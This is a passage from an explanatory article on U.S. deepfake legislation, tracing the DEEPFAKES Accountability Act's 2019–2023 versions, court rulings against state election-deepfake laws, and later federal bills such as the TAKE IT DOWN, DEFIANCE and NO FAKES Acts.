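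Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined him. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as Fortune (2024) reported. In August 2025 he found the whole law unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), but his order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement.

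Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in First Amendment law, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means to serve it. He accepted that California had a compelling interest. The state had cited robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he thought the state had narrower options. It could have punished only lies that actually interfered with voting, punished only false statements about when and where to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez was more persuaded by evidence that crowdsourced fact-checking, such as Community Notes on X, already works at scale.

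Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders could hurt her with some viewers and help her with others, and California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody. Mendez wrote that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke", and the disclaimer's required lettering would often have filled the whole screen.

Clarke's bill differs from AB 2839 in ways that would help it in court. It would allow any deepfake that carried the right marks, whereas California barred most people from distributing covered recordings even with labels. Only the government, the person shown and affiliated organizations could sue under it, not every viewer. It sets no minimum size for captions and requires none on parody, only a watermark that the audience would not notice. Mendez criticized California for making satirists and candidates label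 their work instead of requiring labels on deceptive content in general. Clarke's bill has that general requirement, but he did not rule that such a law would be valid.

Other parts of his reasoning would count against her bill. He relied on precedents that apply strict scrutiny to any rule compelling noncommercial speech, even one that only requires disclosing facts. The bill's standard, a "tendency to cause perceptible individual or societal harm," is at least as vague as harm to a candidate's prospects. Its exemption for federal officials treats speakers differently, as California's exemptions did. The bill also applies all year and to every subject, so the government would have to justify many more labels than a state does with an election law.

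A companion law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Elon Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers. Mendez held in the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that Section 230 overrides the law. He did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment, because California then agreed not to enforce it against online services, according to a court document published by ADF (2025), the legal group that represented The Babylon Bee. The ruling has little bearing on Clarke's bill, because the bill does not require platforms to remove anything and because Congress, unlike a state, can override Section 230.

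Laws in Hawaii and Montana have fared no better. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she found the law discriminated by content and speaker. The Babylon Bee had challenged that law too.

Montana's law, passed in 2025, prohibits AI-generated content meant to deceive voters within 60 days of an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent out campaign material with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The law carries criminal and civil penalties and requires disclaimers written by the government, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v.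 Austin Knudsen*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law violated the First Amendment, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Clarke's bill covers recordings intended for the internet, so it would not have applied to Bartel's images if he had only printed them. If he had posted them and a reasonable person would have taken them for real, he would have needed a caption.

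The plaintiffs in these cases are satirists and political campaigners who publish openly. In 2019 Ray Walsh, a privacy specialist, told the Washington Examiner that mandatory watermarks would mainly affect joke videos not meant to fool anyone. The lawsuits are consistent with his prediction but don't prove it, because anonymous fraudsters who ignore a law have no reason to challenge it in court.

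California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in states including California, Hawaii and Montana, but a federal law such as Clarke's could also face challenges in every other circuit.

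## The 2021 and 2023 versions and the federal bills that followed

Clarke reintroduced the bill on April 8, 2021, with few changes. It still required an embedded watermark and placed no duties on online platforms. She introduced it again on September 20, 2023. By then, generative AI tools had let people with no technical skill make convincing fakes, and she rewrote the bill's technology provisions. In the *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023), she also changed the official purpose from "to combat the spread of disinformation" to protecting national security and giving victims legal recourse.

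### What the 2023 version changed

| Subject | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mark inside a video file | Embedded digital watermark | Content provenance or similar technology |
| Text on a video with sound | Statement that it is altered, with a description | The same, plus a link or icon |
| Text on a photograph or silent video | Statement and description | Statement, plus either a description or a link or icon |
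| Companies that make deepfake tools | Tools must be able to add the marks; no penalty | Similar duty, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Online platforms | No duties | Must be able to add the marks and must have a system to detect deepfakes, enforced by the FTC |
| Lawsuits against the deepfake itself | No filing fees for people seeking to restore their reputation | No fee waiver |

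The 2023 text switches from watermarks to provenance, but a watermark would probably still qualify, because the text requires "technologies, such as content provenance technologies", that identify a video as altered or AI-generated. When it announced the bill, the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2023) still described the measure as a requirement to "digitally watermark" deepfakes. The Attorney General could require metadata either embedded in the file or linked to it. As in 2021, the requirement covers only moving pictures, although by 2023 a fake photograph or a cloned voice was at least as easy to make as a fake video.

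The new icon must signal that "generative artificial intelligence or similar technology" altered or produced the recording, but the bill's definition of a deepfake still does not mention AI. Someone who faked a video by ordinary editing would have to attach an icon that misdescribed how the video was made, unless a court read "similar technology" very broadly.

The platform duties respond to the complaint that the bill did not regulate platforms, and they restore the detection duty from the 2019 draft. The 2023 version applies to any commercial site or app, however small, with a forum for users' content. The Department of Homeland Security would also run a program through which platforms could warn one another and news organizations about malicious deepfakes.

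But a platform that found a deepfake would not have to remove it, label it or tell anyone. It would need the "technical capability" to add provenance data and disclosures, but the bill states no duty to use that capability or to preserve data that a creator had already attached. Saliba (2023) wrote in the ABC News report *Bill would criminalize 'extremely harmful' online 'deepfakes'* that platforms hosting AI-generated content would have to display its origins. The bill's text does not require this, though the FTC could write rules to fill some of the gap.

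The text also sets no standard of accuracy for detection, so a platform could comply with a poor detector. If it then labeled what the detector flagged, it might discredit genuine recordings, as the false warning did in the second Bristol experiment. The platform has to look for every "deepfake", a wider category than the recordings that need labels, because it includes fakes that are harmless or made with consent, such as David Beckham's multilingual malaria appeal.

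Some of the smaller revisions are improvements. In 2021, the definition of a "false audiovisual identification record" seemed to require a recording to meet five conditions at once. It now requires only one of the five, along with use of the recording to assume someone's identity. Software companies that ignored their duties would face FTC penalties. But dropping the fee waiver makes the bill less useful to the poorer victims Mutale Nkonde was concerned about. The section on impersonation also has a new error, citing exceptions in "section 4041(j)" instead of section 1041(j).

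Clarke did not address most of the EFF's objections. The bill still uses "humiliate" without defining it, counts "misrepresentation" as a harm, and exempts federal officials acting for public safety or national security from the caption requirement. The civil penalty still applies without intent to harm.

### Clarke's case in 2023 and the response

Clarke argued that the country stood "at the precipice of a new era of disinformation warfare", with few laws to deal with it. She said that prosecutors, regulators and victims needed better tools, and that the law needed a clear standard for identifying deepfakes. Ivey, the Maryland Democrat who cosponsored the bill, focused more on fraud and added that Congress had to be "very careful with our legislative language".

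Her office's announcement also said she had first introduced the bill to help victims of deepfake pornography. That account is incomplete, since in 2019 she had written mostly about the coming election.

The next election was again a large part of the argument in 2023. Saliba cited a Republican Party advertisement with fabricated images of Joe Biden, and a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president that had used AI to imitate Donald Trump's voice. Even without a federal law, Google had already announced that it would require election advertisers to disclose synthetic media, and TikTok was launching a tool for creators to label AI-generated content.

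Clarke told ABC News that she expected First Amendment challenges but believed the text, which her office had drafted with legal advice, was sound. Henry Ajder, a researcher who has mapped the use of deepfakes online, thought the bill might be too narrow because it dealt only with fakes of people. It would not have covered the fake picture of the Pentagon on fire that had briefly moved the financial markets earlier that year. Ajder's objection is compatible with the EFF's, because the bill covers a great deal of harmless speech about people but no dangerous fakes that show only places or events.

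The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on risks from AI, criticized the bill's basic design in *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024). The penalties apply only to missing disclosures, so people could keep making and sharing harmful deepfakes as long as they labeled them. The institute also called the exemption for federal officials a potentially wide loophole. It wanted the disclosures to name the AI model, its version and its developer, so that investigators could trace a fake to the company whose tool produced it. That would help most when the maker used a commercial product and left its identifying data in place, and would do little when the maker used free software and stripped the data out.

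### Three bills and no votes

The bill had fewer cosponsors each time, with 28 in 2019, 23 in 2021 and one in 2023, all of them Democrats. The House sent every version to the same three committees. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* gives the 2021 version's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee that October. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 5586* lists no hearing or vote on the 2023 version, only its introduction and its referrals to the committees and two subcommittees, all on the same day.

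The 2023 version died on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended, according to BillTrack50's *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act*. Clarke does not appear to have introduced the bill again in the current Congress, which runs until January 2027.

The committees do not seem to have explained why they didn't act on the bill, so any explanation of its failure is inference. The lack of Republican support is an obvious possible reason, but it can't be the only one, because Democrats controlled the House while the first two versions were pending. Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas, who chaired the crime subcommittee, and Bennie Thompson, who still chaired Homeland Security, both cosponsored the bill in 2021, and either could have arranged a hearing.

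The bill's breadth probably counted against it. It combined new crimes, civil suits, software rules and a Homeland Security task force, so it fell under the jurisdiction of three committees and contained several provisions that could raise First Amendment objections. There is less evidence of industry opposition. Quiver Quantitative lists no companies lobbying on the 2023 version, though it warns that disclosures can arrive late, and companies have little reason to fight a bill that nobody expects to advance. The fall from 23 cosponsors to one, Ivey, could mean that members had lost confidence in the approach or that Clarke recruited less. Nobody else signed on in more than 15 months, although members can do so after a bill is introduced.

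### Later bills on research and labels

Since Clarke first introduced her bill, Congress has passed several laws that deal with deepfakes in some way and considered many more bills, some of which resemble hers. Although her bill came early, the resemblance is weak evidence that it influenced later legislation, since legislators facing the same problem tend to propose the same few remedies.

The research law, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act, was enacted in December 2020. It is named after the technique behind many early deepfakes, in which one neural network generates images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The law directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support research on measurements and standards. Clarke's bill also provided for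 detection research, through a Homeland Security task force, but it was mainly about labels and penalties, which the IOGAN Act does not contain. The overlap on detection does not suggest that either borrowed from the other.

One bill is clearly linked to the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, because Clarke wrote both. In May 2023 she introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements containing AI-generated images or video. Its subject was much narrower, but within political advertising it was broader, because it covered AI-generated images whether or not they showed a real person or deceived anyone. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill shows Clarke developing her own idea, but it is not evidence that the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act influenced other members.

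Other bills of the same period would have required labels on AI-generated content in general. The Future of Life Institute described three:

- The AI Labeling Act, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would have required AI systems to attach a notice identifying the tool used and the date, in a form that was hard to remove where possible.
- The AI Disclosure Act, from Representative Ritchie Torres, would have put a fixed one-sentence disclaimer on everything that generative AI produced.
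- The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, from Representatives Anna Eshoo and Neal Dunn, would have required machine-readable disclosures and made large parts of the internet display them.

These versions also expired in January 2025. Like Clarke's bill, they are meant to let people know when they are looking at something synthetic, but they focus on the developer of the tool, who can add a mark automatically, while hers focuses on the person who makes the fake. Several, like her 2023 version, treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices under the FTC's existing powers, which is standard in consumer legislation. Torres also introduced his bill a few months before Clarke added FTC enforcement to hers, so his bill could just as easily have influenced hers.

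Congress had passed none of these labeling requirements when the 2026 midterm campaign began. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, $187 million had been spent promoting AI-generated political advertisements. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, Fortune reported that month. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

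That figure measures how seldom campaigns volunteer a label, not how many deepfakes Clarke's bill would have covered. Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. Her bill would not require a label on a generated picture of a farm or a crowd, because such a picture does not falsely show a real person. Another use was a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The people who made it for the internet would have had to mark and caption it if the candidate had not consented and a reasonable viewer would have believed it.

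### Sexual deepfakes and the limits of a label

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on May 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law creates new crimes for publishing intimate images and new duties for platforms. It covers both real pictures shared without consent and deepfakes. The FTC began enforcing the platform duties in May 2026. The agency says a platform must remove an image, along with any identical copies it knows about, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

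Like the new law, Clarke's bill had criminal penalties for some sexual deepfakes, and its 2023 version gave the FTC power over platforms. But her bill would have punished the maker for leaving off a label, and platforms would have had no duty to take anything down. The new law punishes publication and lets the victim get the image removed without finding out who made it. That is more useful to someone in Rana Ayyub's position, though it can't undo what people have already seen. The law also raises the concern Citron had about the Sasse bill, that platforms under legal pressure would delete legitimate posts, because a 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a complaint.

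The campaign for the law drew on particular cases. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who sponsored it, began a Senate speech recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024) with the case of a high school student who had used AI to "nudify" a classmate's picture and shared the result around the school. The classmate's parents reported it to the social media company without success. The law's removal duty directly addresses this kind of case. The FTC also credits the first lady, Melania Trump, with championing the law.

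Like Clarke's bill, the DEFIANCE Act gives victims a right to sue, but the two bills take opposite approaches to labels. The version the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, applies to a sexual deepfake "regardless of whether a label" or its context indicates that it is fake. The bill's findings state that labels do not mitigate the harm to the person shown. Citron made much the same argument against labels in 2019.

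The clause closes a possible loophole. The bill covers only images that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture "when viewed as a whole". Without the clause, a defendant could argue that a large caption across the bottom made the whole image easy to recognize as fake. Under Clarke's bill, adding the same caption would be most of what the defendant had to do to comply.

Suppose a man makes a realistic fake sex video of a woman he used to work with, marks it as Clarke's bill requires and sends it to a friend who asked for it. Clarke's bill would give her no claim against either of them. Under the DEFIANCE Act she could sue the man for making and sharing the video and the friend for soliciting and receiving it, provided each knew, or recklessly ignored, that she had not consented. She could recover either her actual damages, including the defendant's profits, or $150,000, which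 rises to $250,000 if the conduct was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The court could order the defendant to delete the video and pay her legal fees, and could let her use a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation, or from her eighteenth birthday if that was later.

The $150,000 figure more likely comes from the 2022 law that the DEFIANCE Act amends than from Clarke's bill, which has the same amount as its top fixed sum. The 2022 law already let people sue over real intimate images and set the same figure. The DEFIANCE Act also lacks the lawsuit against the deepfake itself that Clarke's bill allows, although its findings acknowledge that victims may not be able to discover who made the image. A right to sue under either bill may be of little use to a victim when the maker is anonymous.

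The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent after an outcry over AI-generated images, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Later that month, its House supporters, Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Republican Laurel Lee of Florida, said their talks with House leaders were making progress. The House still had not voted by November 17, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on*, 2026). Hilton says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her are online. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of members' positions, lists the bill as waiting at the House desk.

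According to DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, Ocasio-Cortez, a sponsor of the DEFIANCE Act, believes it has stalled because her name is on it. House leaders may have other reasons. Digital rights advocates often oppose internet legislation, but some support this bill. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, Fight for the Future praises it as specific enough to leave other online speech alone, and warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it breaks in December. The bill has stalled even though it has Republican supporters and passed the Senate without objection, so party alone may not explain the fate of Clarke's bill either.

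### A right to one's own likeness

The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, grew out of worries among performers and the entertainment industry about imitations of their voices and faces. Its sponsors circulated a draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and May 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The 2023 draft treated a person's likeness as a kind of property, and made people liable for producing or distributing a nearly indistinguishable replica without permission. A disclaimer was no defense, the Future of Life Institute noted. The owner of a likeness could therefore object to an unauthorized copy even when everybody knew it was a copy. Clarke's bill also depends on consent, but it is concerned with whether the audience might be deceived and harmed, so an honest label is enough to comply.

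The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the 2026 version on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). BillTrack50 lists eight Democratic and eight Republican sponsors, including Adam Schiff, who had chaired the June 2019 House hearing. But on September 30 Cruz, the senator behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act, blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The article described a long dispute over how to regulate AI between Cruz and Blackburn, a fellow Republican from Tennessee.

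The EFF opposes the bill too. Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that it would create "another layer of internet censorship" without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. This is a more serious charge than the EFF's 2019 complaint that trolls would ignore Clarke's labels, because a rule that leads platforms to remove replicas can take lawful parody or commentary offline before any court has considered it.

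In December 2025, Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) to combat cyberstalking and violations of intimate privacy. The bill would amend the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Section 230. Clarke's advisers had earlier set aside the option of amending Section 230. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee.
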